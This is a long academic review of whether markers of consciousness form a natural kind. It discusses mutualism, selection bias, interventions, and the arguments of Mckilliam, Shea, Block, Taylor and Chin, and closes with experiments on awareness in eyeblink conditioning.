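Abilities might also correlate because each one helps the others develop. The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed this in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. For example, a good memory helps a child learn words, and a larger vocabulary helps her reason. The model is called "mutualism" because it adapts equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. In simulations, abilities became positively correlated even though the resources for developing them were initially unrelated.

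The equations become simple once the abilities have stopped growing. Each ability's final level is the level it would have reached alone, plus a contribution from each of the others:

x<sub>i</sub> = K<sub>i</sub> + M × (sum of the other abilities' final levels)

K<sub>i</sub> is the level ability i would reach alone, and M is the strength of the help, which is the same for every pair in this simple version.

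Suppose there are four abilities, M is 0.2, and the levels the abilities would reach alone are unrelated and vary equally from person to person. Solving the four equations gives a correlation of 0.67 between the final levels of any two abilities. All six correlations are the same, so the tetrad condition holds too. A psychologist who saw only the final scores could fit one general factor to them, although no such factor had contributed to anyone's development.

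The model differs from Spearman's in what should happen when someone changes one ability. If training added 10 points to the level one ability could reach on its own, that ability's final level would rise by 12.5 points and each of the others by about 4.2. If a common cause were the whole explanation, training that affected only one ability would leave the others unchanged.

If markers of consciousness strengthen one another, as mutualism proposes, they could still form a natural kind in Boyd's sense, which Bayne and Shea accept. Mutualism therefore challenges the claim that one property underlies the markers, but not the use of some markers to predict others.

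The comparison with intelligence has limits. Van der Maas and colleagues wanted to explain differences between people that build up over years, whereas a person can become conscious of a sound and lose awareness of it within seconds. Markers that strengthen one another would have to do so very quickly, which is possible because signals pass back and forth between brain areas in a fraction of a second. Consciousness researchers also have an advantage over intelligence researchers, who can't switch a person's general intelligence on and off, because they can make a volunteer aware of a stimulus on one trial and unaware of it on the next.

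Psychologists have repeatedly confirmed that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, but they still disagree about why. Consciousness researchers should therefore not expect to learn the cause of a cluster just by showing that it is strong and repeatable.

### How choosing cases can create a correlation

Researchers can also create a correlation by leaving cases out. Suppose that of 400 patients, 100 have both of two unrelated signs, 100 have neither, 100 have only the first, and 100 have only the second. Doctors are confident in classifying patients with both signs or neither, so the researchers include all of them. Patients with only one sign are harder to classify, so the researchers include just a quarter of them.

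| | All patients | Patients in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 100 | 100 |
| First sign only | 100 | 25 |
| Second sign only | 100 | 25 |
| Neither sign | 100 | 100 |

Among all the patients, the second sign occurs in half of those with the first and half of those without it. In the study, 80% of patients with the first sign have the second (100 of 125), compared with 20% of those without the first (25 of 125). The signs therefore look closely related in the study, although neither influences the other and they have no common cause.

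The natural kind strategy begins with clear cases, so it matters how researchers choose them. If a case counts as clear only when its markers agree, the choice of cases will help produce the cluster. Researchers can reduce this risk by using one marker to choose cases and then measuring the others. Choosing volunteers solely by what they report cannot create a correlation between report and an unrelated brain response, though it can exaggerate an existing correlation.

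Selection can also hide a cluster. The statistician Joseph Berkson described a related problem with hospital records in 1946. If a hospital admits only patients with at least one of the two signs, the 100 patients with neither will be missing from its records. Every admitted patient who lacks the first sign will have the second, compared with half of those who have the first. In the records, each sign will appear to make the other less likely.

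The best check is to study everyone in a defined group, such as all patients admitted to a ward in a given year, including those who are hard to classify. If the association disappears, the original choice of cases probably created it.

### What interventions would show

Correlations describe how things vary when researchers leave them alone. In an intervention, a researcher changes one thing and sees what else changes. An ideal intervention affects the other markers only through the thing she changed. The four explanations predict different results for such experiments.

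| Explanation | Effect of changing one marker by itself | Effect of changing something else |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The other markers stay the same | Changing the common cause changes every marker |
| Markers strengthen one another | Other markers change too | A change that reaches any one marker can spread to the rest |
| Overlapping parts | The other markers stay the same unless the change reaches a part they share | Changing different parts affects different combinations of markers |
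| Choice of cases | The other markers stay the same | Adding the missing cases weakens or removes the correlation |

Aphasia is close to an intervention on one marker, since it can remove report while sparing memory and action. This is evidence that report does not sustain the other markers, at least from moment to moment. But it does not show that the markers have a common cause, because the overlapping parts model also allows someone to lose one marker and keep the rest.

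To distinguish a common cause from overlapping parts, researchers would need to intervene in several ways. In the four-marker example, an intervention that lowers the common factor by one standard deviation lowers marker A by 0.9 and marker D by 0.6 standard deviations. Any other intervention that works only by changing the common factor should change A and D in the same 3:2 ratio. If the markers instead depend on many separate parts, some of them shared, one intervention might mainly affect A and another mainly D.

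General anaesthesia is poorly suited to this purpose because the drugs change many brain processes at once, so every marker could disappear even if the markers had no single cause. For instance, a drug that suppressed most of Thomson's elements would lower all four scores. Masking is more selective, since the volunteer stays awake and loses awareness of only one stimulus. But a mask can also weaken the brain's response to the stimulus. A researcher would have to show that the markers disappeared because the volunteer was unaware of the stimulus, not because too little information about it remained.

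### Mckilliam's alternative to theory testing

The philosopher Andy Mckilliam is a main defender of inferring one mechanism from a cluster. In 2024, he presented natural kind reasoning as an alternative to testing theories of consciousness against each other. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025), he explains why he doubts that theory testing will be enough.

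One reason is that the winning theory might not answer all the questions. Global workspace theory is hard to apply to other species. The neuroscientist Björn Merker's midbrain theory mainly concerns which creatures are conscious, and offers little guidance about whether a person consciously sees something she is not attending to.

Mckilliam also doubts that the tests will show which theory is correct. Rival theories describe different processes, such as making information widely available or monitoring one's own mental states, and all these processes are real. Supporters of each theory can keep learning about their chosen process without showing that it is responsible for experience. To decide between two theories, an experimenter needs a case where their predictions differ. But in such a case, probably nobody can be sure whether the subject is conscious, so researchers may reasonably rely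 on the theory they already prefer.

Mckilliam's alternative, described in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025), uses inference to the best explanation repeatedly. It follows the natural kind strategy and starts from people's fallible reports of their experiences. When reports later conflict with other evidence, researchers use what they know about the mechanism to decide which to trust.

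Mckilliam's model is the measurement of temperature. People noticed that things that felt hotter also made fluids expand more, and they inferred that temperature caused both the sensation and the expansion. If one bucket of water feels warmer than another but a thermometer gives the same reading for both, someone could suggest that sensations and thermometer readings have no common cause. Mckilliam replies, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Ian Hacking, that their usual agreement would then be a "preposterous coincidence". If the thermometer is working, the person has more likely misjudged the water's temperature.

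This argument rules out chance, but markers can also correlate reliably without a common cause, because they strengthen one another, because they share parts or because of how researchers chose the cases. The temperature example is convincing partly because anyone can test it by intervening. Heating the water changes both the thermometer reading and the sensation in a person's hand, while breaking the thermometer does not change how the water feels. Researchers would need comparable results for the markers of consciousness to be as confident that those markers have a common cause.

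#### The case of mental imagery

Mckilliam's most detailed example is aphantasia, a condition in which people report having no mental images. If one eye receives a red pattern and the other a green one, people see the two patterns alternately, and imagining red beforehand makes most people more likely to see the red pattern first. A 2018 study found almost no such effect in people with aphantasia. Later studies found that these people's skin showed a weaker fear response to frightening stories, though not to frightening pictures, and that their pupils did not respond to the brightness of objects they were asked to imagine.

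Mckilliam suggests that a distinct kind of information processing produces conscious imagery along with all of these effects. The range of measures makes chance an unlikely explanation. However, most of the evidence comes from comparing people who report imagery with people who do not, so it cannot rule out that each task draws on several separate processes for recalling how things look, and that people with aphantasia are weak in many of them. The findings are also not entirely consistent. Mckilliam notes that people with low imagery scores, like other people, took longer to mentally rotate an object the further they had to turn it. Another study found that trying *not* to imagine something affected what people saw first just as imagining it did. The philosopher Bence Nanay takes this as evidence that unconscious imagery produces the effect.

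Mckilliam derives a prediction from the example of someone who denies having imagery but shows all three bodily and perceptual effects. She might be wrong about her experience, or her imagery might be entirely unconscious. If it is unconscious, she belongs to a third group, different from people with conscious imagery and people with none. Researchers could look for differences in thinking and brain activity that mark out this group. If a thorough search found no such group, it would be more likely that she was mistaken.

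The prediction could help settle whether her report is accurate. But Mckilliam's case assumes that researchers have already ruled out explanations on which imagery and the three effects have no common cause. His argument therefore shows how to use a common cause once researchers have found one, but not how to rule out the rival explanations.

#### Where the method begins

Mckilliam himself sees a problem with how the method begins. *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* compares it to Newton's method, which finds where a curve crosses zero by repeatedly improving a first guess. For the curve x² − 1, a first guess of 2 leads to 1.25, then 1.025, and eventually 1. A first guess of −2 leads to −1, which is equally correct. Similarly, researchers who begin by trusting reports might arrive at one mechanism, while those who begin by trusting accurate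 performance might arrive at another. Repeating the inference would then strengthen their disagreement.

Davoody Beni (2026) raises a different objection in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, arguing that inference to the best explanation is incompatible with Mckilliam's aim of a method that is neutral between theories of consciousness. The four-marker example gives this objection some force. The correlations fit Spearman's model and Thomson's equally well, so anyone who prefers one has to appeal to something else, such as simplicity or a view about how brains work. But a method can depend on background beliefs without depending on a particular theory of consciousness. Supporters of rival theories could agree, for example, that an intervention on a common cause should change every marker.

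Mckilliam also hopes to use the method beyond humans. If fish showed several of the abilities that go with conscious perception in people, and masking removed those abilities together, he would take this as strong evidence that fish have experiences. *Extrapolating other consciousnesses* argues that neither inference to the best explanation nor argument from analogy is sufficient by itself for such conclusions, and recommends combining them.

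### What would favour a single cause

Researchers could better defend natural kind reasoning against its rivals if they treated the common cause as a hypothesis to test. Finding a mechanism would help, as it did with hepatitis C. Shea also gives the example of genetics, where biologists proposed genes to explain regular patterns of inheritance years before they found that DNA was the physical basis of those patterns.

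To make a comparable discovery about consciousness, researchers would have to identify the mechanism separately from the markers. Otherwise the supposed mechanism might only summarise them, like the total of Thomson's elements. One of Shea's hypothetical candidates is synchronised activity that links the back of the brain with the prefrontal cortex and makes information available for many uses. Researchers could measure this activity directly and check whether it screened off the markers from one another. They could also disrupt it in several ways, such as with magnetic pulses or a drug. If it were the common cause, all the markers should weaken in roughly the same proportions each time, and equally strong disruptions elsewhere should not have this effect.

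New predictions would provide further support, especially if the rival explanations did not make them. Sleep research illustrates this kind of prediction. Sleepers' eye movements, heart rate, breathing and reports on waking form clusters that correlate with different patterns of electrical activity in the brain. Slow brain waves, for instance, predict a lower heart rate. Shea thinks there is good evidence that one process unifies the features of REM sleep, the stage in which the eyes move rapidly, although researchers have not fully described that process.

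For consciousness, researchers could use a proposed mechanism to predict a marker nobody has examined and how strongly it should respond when they disrupt the mechanism. If the marker responded as predicted, and changing it alone left the others unchanged, a common cause would become much more likely than alternative explanations. If changing it altered the others, or if each way of disrupting the mechanism affected a different group of markers, researchers would have reason to think the cluster had no single cause.

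## One cluster or several, and which one is consciousness

Suppose researchers found one mechanism that produces report, memory, voluntary action and several brain responses. The mechanism might be consciousness, or it might only make information available for report, memory and action, while consciousness depends on something else in the brain. Report, memory and voluntary action would appear together either way, because a person needs access to information to report it, remember it or act on it deliberately.

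### Block's puzzle

In 2007 Ned Block asked how anyone could tell these possibilities apart. Researchers find out what people experience mainly by asking them, and people can report only what they have access to. If some experiences occur without access, reports will never reveal them. Taylor (2022), in *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness*, stresses that Block's puzzle does not assume such experiences exist.

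Two leading theories disagree about which cluster is consciousness. Supporters of global workspace theory think that what a person sees becomes conscious only when attention boosts the information into the workspace. Supporters of recurrent processing theory think that visual experience arises whenever signals loop back and forth within the visual cortex, even if the information never reaches the workspace. If an experimenter finds such looping in a volunteer who reports nothing, workspace theorists will call it unconscious processing, while recurrent processing theorists will call it an unreported experience.

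Block contrasts consciousness with water. Scientists can draw conclusions about water too far away for anyone ever to observe, because they are certain that being accessible to people is not part of what water is. Few people are equally certain about consciousness. Access may be only a way of detecting experiences, or it may be part of what an experience is.

Block's own answer relies on experiments in which people briefly see several rows of letters. After the letters disappear, a cue indicates which row to recall. People can usually recall whichever row is cued, but they cannot recall all the rows. The brain must therefore briefly hold information about the whole display, which is more than the workspace can take in. Block argues that people consciously see all the letters but have access to only some of them. He supports this with evidence that groups of neurons in the visual cortex compete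 for attention. The losing groups do not pass their information to the workspace, but Block thinks they could still produce experience.

Critics reply that people see the letters only vaguely at first, and that the cue makes one row conscious in enough detail to report. The recall scores fit both accounts. Shea thinks Block is right to look for the best explanation of the evidence, but wants a much wider range of evidence and a systematic search for clusters within it.

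### Shea's test

Shea first defines access so that its relation to consciousness is a factual question. On his definition, information is accessed only if a mechanism is actually making it globally available. Whether people have such a mechanism is an empirical question, though Shea thinks there is good evidence that they do.

Chalmers, by contrast, would revise the idea of access until it fitted consciousness as closely as possible. Shea objects that nobody could then have a reason to believe in experience without access, because any apparent case would lead Chalmers to revise the idea again.

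Shea also denies that Block's uncertainty is unique to consciousness. He gives two cases in which investigators did not have to know at the start whether their evidence was part of the thing they were studying. Atomic number was among the properties by which chemists first identified the element californium. It is also part of what makes something californium, and this did not stop chemists from learning more about it. Biologists once took seriously the idea that similar DNA is what makes two animals members of the same species. They now reject that idea, though similar DNA is still a very good guide to membership, and Shea thinks the best account defines species by common descent.

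For consciousness, Shea proposes collecting many tests, including some with no obvious link to access. Researchers would then use causal modelling to estimate how many underlying properties are needed to explain the results. If the access mechanism were the likely cause of every marker, that would be good evidence that consciousness and access always occur together. It would not show whether they are the same property or two properties linked by a law of nature, and Shea doubts that experiments alone could decide this.

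The results might instead require two underlying properties. Shea imagines that one is a rhythm that synchronises distant parts of the cortex and so gives a person access to information. The other is more local activity that resonates within a small region of cortex, with the help of loops through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. He divides some of the tests between them as follows:

| Effects of the access mechanism | Effects of the local loops |
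|---|---|
| Verbal report | Learning to link a tone with a puff of air that comes after the tone has ended |
| Judging how well one remembers something | A grip that changes with the size of a neighbouring object |
| Fast, synchronised brain waves | Detecting a new combination of visual features |

The division is hypothetical. Normally the local loops would activate the access mechanism, so all six effects would appear together. But sometimes an object's colour might resonate in the local loops without becoming widely available, and then only the effects in the right-hand column would appear. Shea counts this as some evidence that the person is conscious of the colour without having access to it. Everyone in the original sample had both the loops and access, so either could have made them conscious.

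In Shea's comparison with the comedy duo Penn and Teller, the effects in the right-hand column correspond to touching Teller, the silent partner. Researchers might first learn of an experience through access and then confirm it through these effects.

To detect a second cluster, researchers would need enough cases in which one property occurs without the other. In an invented example, the local loops are active in 500 of 1,000 observations, and access follows in 490 of those. Each test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. Two tests of the same property will disagree in about 180 observations, while a test of the loops and a test of access will disagree in about 186. A researcher could easily miss such a small difference and conclude that there is only one cluster. She would probably have to look for conditions in which one property occurs without the other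 much more often.

Shea thinks a single cluster is more likely, and calls it "worth a bet". He allows that there could be many clusters or none, and leaves open what we should conclude about consciousness in that case.

### How a new test could overrule access

If a person passes the new tests but has no access, researchers have to decide which evidence to trust. It is tempting to think they must always trust access, since they used it to develop the new tests. Shea calls this a "beguiling thought" and argues that it is false. The history of hepatitis already includes a test that overruled the symptoms behind it. An invented set of 1,000 cases shows how the same thing could happen with access, in both directions:

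| Access | New test | Cases | Conscious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Passed | 450 | 445 |
| Present | Failed | 50 | 5 |
| Absent | Passed | 50 | 45 |
| Absent | Failed | 450 | 5 |

Judging consciousness by access is right 90% of the time. Of the 500 cases with access, 450 are conscious, and of the 500 without it, 450 are not. The new test is right 98% of the time. It disagrees with access in 100 cases and is right in 90 of them, which are 45 conscious cases without access and 45 unconscious cases with it.

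The example shows that the beguiling thought is logically mistaken. It doesn't show that any real test is better than access, because nobody can directly observe the last column of the table. Suppose 45 of the 50 cases with access alone were conscious, and only 5 of the 50 cases that passed only the new test were. Access would then be right 98% of the time and the new test 90%, yet the number of cases in each row would stay the same. Researchers therefore need some other reason to prefer the new test, such as evidence that it detects the property that is consciousness.

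### Experience or its precursor

Two clusters could also appear if the local loops were an unconscious stage that precedes experience. In *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, Phillips (2018) suggests that the loops would be a good candidate for a "preconscious" system, whose contents become conscious only if attention brings them into the workspace. Consciousness and access would then always go together.

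Shea agrees that finding two properties would not exclude this. But he thinks it would still make experience without access more probable, because it would rule out one way that hypothesis could be false, which is that there is only one property to find.

Shea's main reply is about what the word "consciousness" refers to. He thinks that a concept of this sort refers to whatever property makes people's predictions with it succeed. For example, people know that codeine, acupuncture, deep breathing and turning their attention elsewhere can relieve a pain in the foot. Some of these remedies might work only by blocking access to the pain, but Shea finds it implausible that they all do. If some work by changing the local loops, the loops help explain why predictions about pain succeed, and "pain" refers to what happens in the loops.

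But the cause of a thing can also explain why predictions about it succeed. People who see lightning can predict thunder, because an electrical discharge produces both. The word "thunder" still refers to the sound, not the discharge. Similarly, the local loops could support predictions about pain because they cause it, without being the pain.

Shea thinks his case would be stronger if the loops sometimes produced one of the everyday markers directly, for instance by storing a memory of an event that the person could not report at the time. Such a memory would show that the loops do more than activate the access mechanism. But the person might still not have been conscious of the event when it happened, since an unconscious process could store information that becomes conscious only when she recalls it.

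A sceptic might object that none of this addresses whether activity in the loops would feel like *this*, the experience she is having now. Shea replies that having an experience differs from classifying it. A person can feel an itch without thinking about what kind of feeling it is, and when she does, the thought usually comes after the feeling. Researchers could study the brain activity involved in such thoughts and look for what triggers it.

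If access always has to come before thoughts about an experience, the loops are probably only a precursor to the experience. If the loops trigger those thoughts directly, they are a better candidate for the experience itself. Locating the experience at the later stage would then imply that people's thoughts about their experiences can bypass the experiences.

### Phenomenal concepts and revelation

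The sceptic's question draws on a way of thinking about experience that some philosophers take to rule out the whole strategy. They hold that people have phenomenal concepts, which a person can apply to her own state simply because she is in it. She does not need to infer from her behaviour that she is in pain. Bayne and Shea set out an objection based on these concepts:

1. The concept of consciousness is a phenomenal concept.
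2. A phenomenal concept is not a natural kind concept.
3. The natural kind strategy can succeed only if the concept of consciousness is a natural kind concept.
4. Therefore the strategy cannot succeed.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives a reason to accept the second step. He says people use "water" for an underlying substance, but when they talk about the felt qualities of their experiences, they mean "just those felt qualities themselves", not a hidden kind beneath them.

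Bayne and Shea accept the first step and reject the next two. If a felt quality is a natural kind property, a person can intend to refer to both at once, but she doesn't need to intend this. The strategy depends on whether the property she refers to is a natural kind, whatever she believes about it.

A related objection is that experience reveals its own nature. The philosopher Philip Goff writes that "you know exactly what your pain is" just by attending to it. If nothing about pain is hidden, there seems to be no underlying nature for scientists to discover.

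Bayne and Shea distinguish two things this could mean. In one sense, a person "knows" what her pain is like just by having it. That is true, but it does not threaten the strategy, because she does not learn any fact about pain. In the other sense, she learns substantial truths about the nature of pain by thinking about it as she feels it. This would threaten the strategy only if one of those truths were incompatible with pain being a natural kind. The only example they know of a substantial truth learned this way is Goff's, that if something is pain then it is bad, and a natural kind could be bad.

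They add that researchers could use this strategy even if experience revealed that consciousness was not physical, as long as a law of nature tied consciousness to whatever causes the markers to cluster.

The strategy is still viable after these replies, but they don't help to choose between the two clusters. A person who attends closely to a pain does not find out whether it occurs in local loops or in a wider network.

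### Whether the starting point decides the result

Phillips doubts that researchers agree enough about markers of consciousness to begin looking for clusters. He accepts that explicit verbal report is fairly uncontroversial evidence of consciousness, but he thinks an early choice between other measures could make a difference "dramatic enough to change the number of clusters eventually found".

One such choice is between subjective measures, which rely on what people say they experienced, and objective measures, which rely on how well they perform. Suppose a volunteer says she saw nothing but picks the right shape on 70% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. A researcher using a subjective measure will treat her as unconscious of the shapes, while one using an objective measure may treat her as conscious of them. When the two researchers look for brain activity that distinguishes conscious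 from unconscious perception, they will compare different groups of trials. The first researcher may find a mechanism for access, and the second may find earlier processing in the visual cortex.

Bayne and Shea reply that most researchers already connect consciousness with verbal report, intentional behaviour and memory for events, and understand one another well enough to attend the same conferences and publish in the same journals. They also compare a natural kind to an attractor, a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points. Researchers who began with different markers would each add more, and their lists should converge on the same kind, if there is one.

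The comparison works only if there is just one kind nearby. Bayne and Shea acknowledge that two groups of researchers might arrive at different kinds, as if one had found hepatitis A and the other hepatitis B. They argue that the only way to learn whether researchers will converge is to try the strategy. That is a good reason to try it, but if two groups did reach different kinds, the strategy would not show which group had found consciousness. Mckilliam's comparison with Newton's method has the same problem.

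Researchers could reduce the effect of their starting points by recording every marker on every trial and looking for clusters before they classify any trial as conscious. Supporters of subjective and objective measures could then agree on how many clusters there were, though they might still disagree about which one was consciousness.

### Markers that researchers leave out

Taylor thinks the problem would remain even if researchers agreed on their markers, because they might all have left out some genuine ones. He calls these omissions "false negatives".

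One of Taylor's examples is the task of completing "fri-" without using "frigid". Researchers usually assume that people who answer "frigid" anyway did not consciously see the word. Some of them may have seen it but felt too unsure of what they saw to avoid using it. In a 1999 experiment, people were more likely to avoid the forbidden word when they could earn money for doing so, which fits this explanation. Taylor does not claim that the explanation is correct. If it is, answering "frigid" is sometimes an effect of conscious perception, and researchers have wrongly excluded it from the markers.

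Taylor combines this possibility with another, that consciousness might resemble jade. "Jade" is the name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different chemical compositions. Suppose there are likewise two natural kinds of consciousness, one that always comes with access and one that can occur without it. Suppose also that researchers accept only markers of the first kind and have mistakenly excluded every marker of the second. They will find one cluster, see that it always comes with access and wrongly conclude that consciousness never occurs without access.

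Further research of the same sort would not correct the mistake. On Taylor's account of the strategy, researchers identify a kind as consciousness because it produces the accepted markers, and they then add any other effects of that kind to the list of markers. This never gives them a reason to add the effects of the other kind. The problem would arise even if they had hundreds of correct markers and had missed only two.

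Taylor argues that researchers who instead begin with every proposed marker risk the opposite error. If some of these markers came from an unconscious process that can occur without access, researchers might mistake that process for consciousness.

They might also look for independent evidence of the missing kind. Some experiments compare brain activity in volunteers who report the pictures they see with activity in volunteers who don't have to report them. This helps separate experience from report, but the volunteers who don't report presumably still have access to what they see. A method that could identify experience without any access would itself solve Block's puzzle, making the natural kind strategy unnecessary.

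Taylor's scenario shows that researchers could follow the strategy correctly and still get the wrong answer. How likely this is depends on how the two kinds are related. Taylor suggests the missing kind might be recurrent processing in the visual cortex. But that processing normally comes before access, so its effects should often occur alongside report. Shea also lists it as a possible marker. Researchers would therefore have a fair chance of finding a second cluster, and would then have to ask whether it was experience or a precursor.

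Taylor's argument is more troubling when the missing markers rarely or never occur with the accepted ones. In the word task, for example, nobody can both avoid "frigid" and answer "frigid" on the same trial, so the two responses would not cluster even if both sometimes came from conscious perception.

Taylor concludes that choosing markers is not a preliminary step towards solving the puzzle. The dispute over Block's letter experiments supports him, since it is much more about whether people consciously see the letters they cannot report than about which brain mechanism is responsible.

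### When several kinds fit the evidence

In *Consciousness as a Scientific Concept* (2013), the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that the word "consciousness" does not correspond to a natural kind and that scientists should stop using the concept in their research. Part of her case is that different measures of consciousness disagree. *Toward a Mature Science of Consciousness* (2018) quotes her remark that "depending on what and how you measure, you get different answers" as a reason to doubt that the measures all concern the same phenomenon.

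If Irvine is right, the natural kind strategy will not find consciousness, but the measures may disagree for other reasons. Some may be poor, or they may detect two different kinds, as early observations of hepatitis did. Irvine's conclusion would be better supported if researchers tested and improved the measures and they still formed no stable groups.

Discovering several natural kinds might not be a reason to abandon the concept of consciousness. Taylor points out that some concepts are scientifically useful even though they do not pick out a natural kind, and suggests "hardness" in the study of materials as a possible example.

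Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, considers how researchers could find too many kinds even if they made no mistakes about markers. Some creatures, such as octopuses, fish and late-stage human foetuses, seem neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. Researchers hope to classify them by finding the kind to which all the clear cases belong, but the clear cases may belong to several overlapping kinds.

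For example, every clearly conscious creature might process information in a certain way using a certain type of brain cell. A robot could process information the same way without having those cells. More studies of healthy adults would not show whether the robot was conscious, because healthy adults have both the processing and the cells. In Taylor's scenario, different conscious states belong to different kinds, whereas in Chin's, a single conscious person belongs to several kinds at once, and each kind is a candidate for what "consciousness" means.

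Chin discusses two pessimistic responses besides Irvine's. The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks scientists can learn a lot about human consciousness but will never know the nature of consciousness in general. David Papineau thinks the concept of consciousness does not refer definitely to any one of the kinds, so there is nothing further to know.

Chin proposes that different groups of scientists could stipulate that "consciousness" refers to different kinds, provided that each choice fits the evidence and serves the group's research. Chin argues that biologists already do this with the word "species", and that this doesn't harm their work.

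Many people will feel that consciousness is different. Chalmers writes that stipulation cannot settle whether a mouse or a virus has experiences, since nobody can define a mouse's experience "into or out of existence". Block similarly argues that if scientists decided to call some unfamiliar creature conscious, people could still ask whether its so-called consciousness felt like theirs. Chin replies that stipulation, used under the right conditions, is compatible with people's introspection and intuitions about their own experience.

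The comparison with species is least convincing on this point. Once biologists know which animals interbreed and how they are related, the only question left is how to define "species". But someone who knew exactly which features a robot shared with human beings could still wonder whether it was in pain, and choosing a definition would not tell her. Chin could reply that there is no further fact to know, as Papineau's view suggests. But Chin would have to defend that claim separately, because the markers would cluster in the same way whether or not it was true.

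## Whether the proposed signs cluster in humans

*The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch 2020) contains the most detailed proposal about which abilities belong in the cluster. According to Birch's facilitation hypothesis, perceiving a stimulus consciously rather than unconsciously makes it easier for a person to do a range of things with it, when the stimulus and the difficulty of the task stay the same. Besides verbal report, Birch suggests three abilities: learning to connect events separated in time, adjusting quickly when a learned rule reverses, and learning connections between different senses. Shea and Bayne had already suggested the first of these, along with the ability to avoid using a word one has just seen.

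Most of the experiments on healthy volunteers test whether consciousness helps with a single ability. To find out whether the abilities cluster, researchers have to measure several of them in the same people.

### Learning across a gap

In eyeblink conditioning, a volunteer hears a tone and feels a puff of air on her eye. After enough repetitions, she blinks at the tone before the puff arrives. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff comes. In trace conditioning, the tone stops first, typically leaving half a second to a second of silence before the puff. Experimenters often add a second sound that never comes with a puff. If the volunteer blinks more at the tone than at the second sound, she has learned the difference.

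In *Classical-Conditioning and Brain Systems*, Clark and Squire (1998) asked volunteers after training how the sounds and puffs were related. Volunteers learned in the delay version whether or not they had noticed the relationship, but they learned in the trace version only if they had noticed it. People with amnesia, who also could not report the relationship, learned in the delay version too. The groups were small, with at most seven aware and seven unaware volunteers in a comparison.

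Clark and Squire inferred that there are two memory systems: the cerebellum and brainstem handle delay conditioning without consciousness, while trace conditioning needs the hippocampus and conscious memory. In *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), they tried to control awareness directly by distracting some volunteers with a demanding task and explaining the relationship to others in advance. According to Birch, distracted volunteers who could not report the relationship still managed delay conditioning but not trace conditioning. He adds that two other groups, in 2001 and 2004, replicated the central finding about trace conditioning.

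The "unaware" volunteers in these experiments could hear the tone and feel the puff, but they did not know that one predicted the other. The experiments therefore show that learning across a gap goes with conscious knowledge of a relationship between stimuli, whereas the facilitation hypothesis compares conscious with unconscious perception of a stimulus.

### Whether delay conditioning needs awareness too

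Delay conditioning is a useful control. If distraction prevents trace conditioning but not delay conditioning, the distraction can't simply have stopped the volunteer from hearing the tone. Shea and Bayne also wanted to compare the two kinds of conditioning in vegetative patients. If a patient could learn in the delay version but not the trace version, they would take this as evidence that she was not conscious of the tone, the puff or the relationship between them. That inference fails if delay conditioning also depends on awareness.

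Several laboratories have found that delay eyeblink conditioning, like trace conditioning, depends on awareness. In *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (2011), the psychologist Peter Lovibond and colleagues used Clark and Squire's procedure in two experiments. Only participants who were aware of the relationship between the stimuli learned, in both the delay and trace versions. *Parallel acquisition of awareness and differential delay eyeblink conditioning* (2012) reports that delay conditioning and knowledge of this relationship developed at about the same time.

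Squire's group replied that telling two sounds apart might require conscious memory, so a purer test would use only one sound. But nearly everyone quickly works out that a single tone predicts a puff. In *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, Lovibond and colleagues (2013) hid the relationship by telling 166 students they were in a study of hearing. On each trial with a tone, the students heard spoken letters at different volumes and had to say which letter matched the tone. Some puffs came without a tone, which disguised the relationship further.

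Afterwards, 114 students answered at least four of five questions about the relationship correctly. They showed stronger conditioning than the other 52, and the difference was about the same in the delay and trace versions. The 52 showed a weak tendency to blink at the tone, just short of statistical significance. This tendency was weaker when the experimenters counted only the 37 lowest scorers as unaware, which suggests that some of the 52 had partly understood the relationship.

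These results are correlations, so awareness and conditioning might be separate products of the same training. Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond (2016), in *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, tested this by changing what people knew. Their 80 students learned two tasks, one with coloured shapes and one with tones and air puffs. The experimenters then interleaved the tasks so that one shape always preceded the puff for 60 students, while the other 20 saw shapes that predicted nothing.

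| What the students heard about the tasks | Students who knew which shape predicted the puff |
|---|---|
| Which shape came before the puff | 20 of 20 |
| That the tasks were related, but not how | 16 of 20 |
| Nothing | 9 of 20 |

The fully informed students blinked mainly at the shape that predicted the puff from the first block of trials. The 15 who never learned which shape this was showed no reliable sign of conditioning, although their tasks had required them to attend to both the shapes and the puffs. This is good evidence that knowing the relationship affects blinking, but 15 people are too few to rule out a small amount of unconscious learning.

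A person who knows that a puff is coming might also blink on purpose. Weidemann and colleagues removed blinks that began early and were unusually large, a common but disputed way to exclude deliberate ones. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* (2017) describes the role of deliberate blinking as unsolved. Deliberate blinks could explain why aware people blink more, but not why unaware people failed to learn in the delay version, where Clark and Squire's theory predicts that they would learn.

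Some researchers still find that unaware people can learn. In *Awareness and differential eyeblink conditioning* (2020), Bolaram, Coe and colleagues played 200 sounds to each of 60 students who were watching a silent film. Each student heard two kinds of sound, one of which came with a puff of air to the eye. When the sounds were a tone and white noise, aware and unaware students learned equally well. When they were tones of 1,000 and 1,400 hertz, aware students learned earlier, but unaware students eventually learned too. With tones of 1,000 and 1,150 hertz nobody learned, although 15 of the 20 students in that group knew which tone came with the puff, so awareness was not enough for conditioning either.

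Bolaram and colleagues counted students as aware only if they answered at least 12 of 14 questions correctly and marked the timing of the puff on a diagram. Students with partial knowledge could therefore have been classed as unaware. In the 2013 experiment, by contrast, the evidence for unconscious learning weakened as the researchers became stricter about whom they called unaware. Part of the disagreement may be about who counted as unaware.

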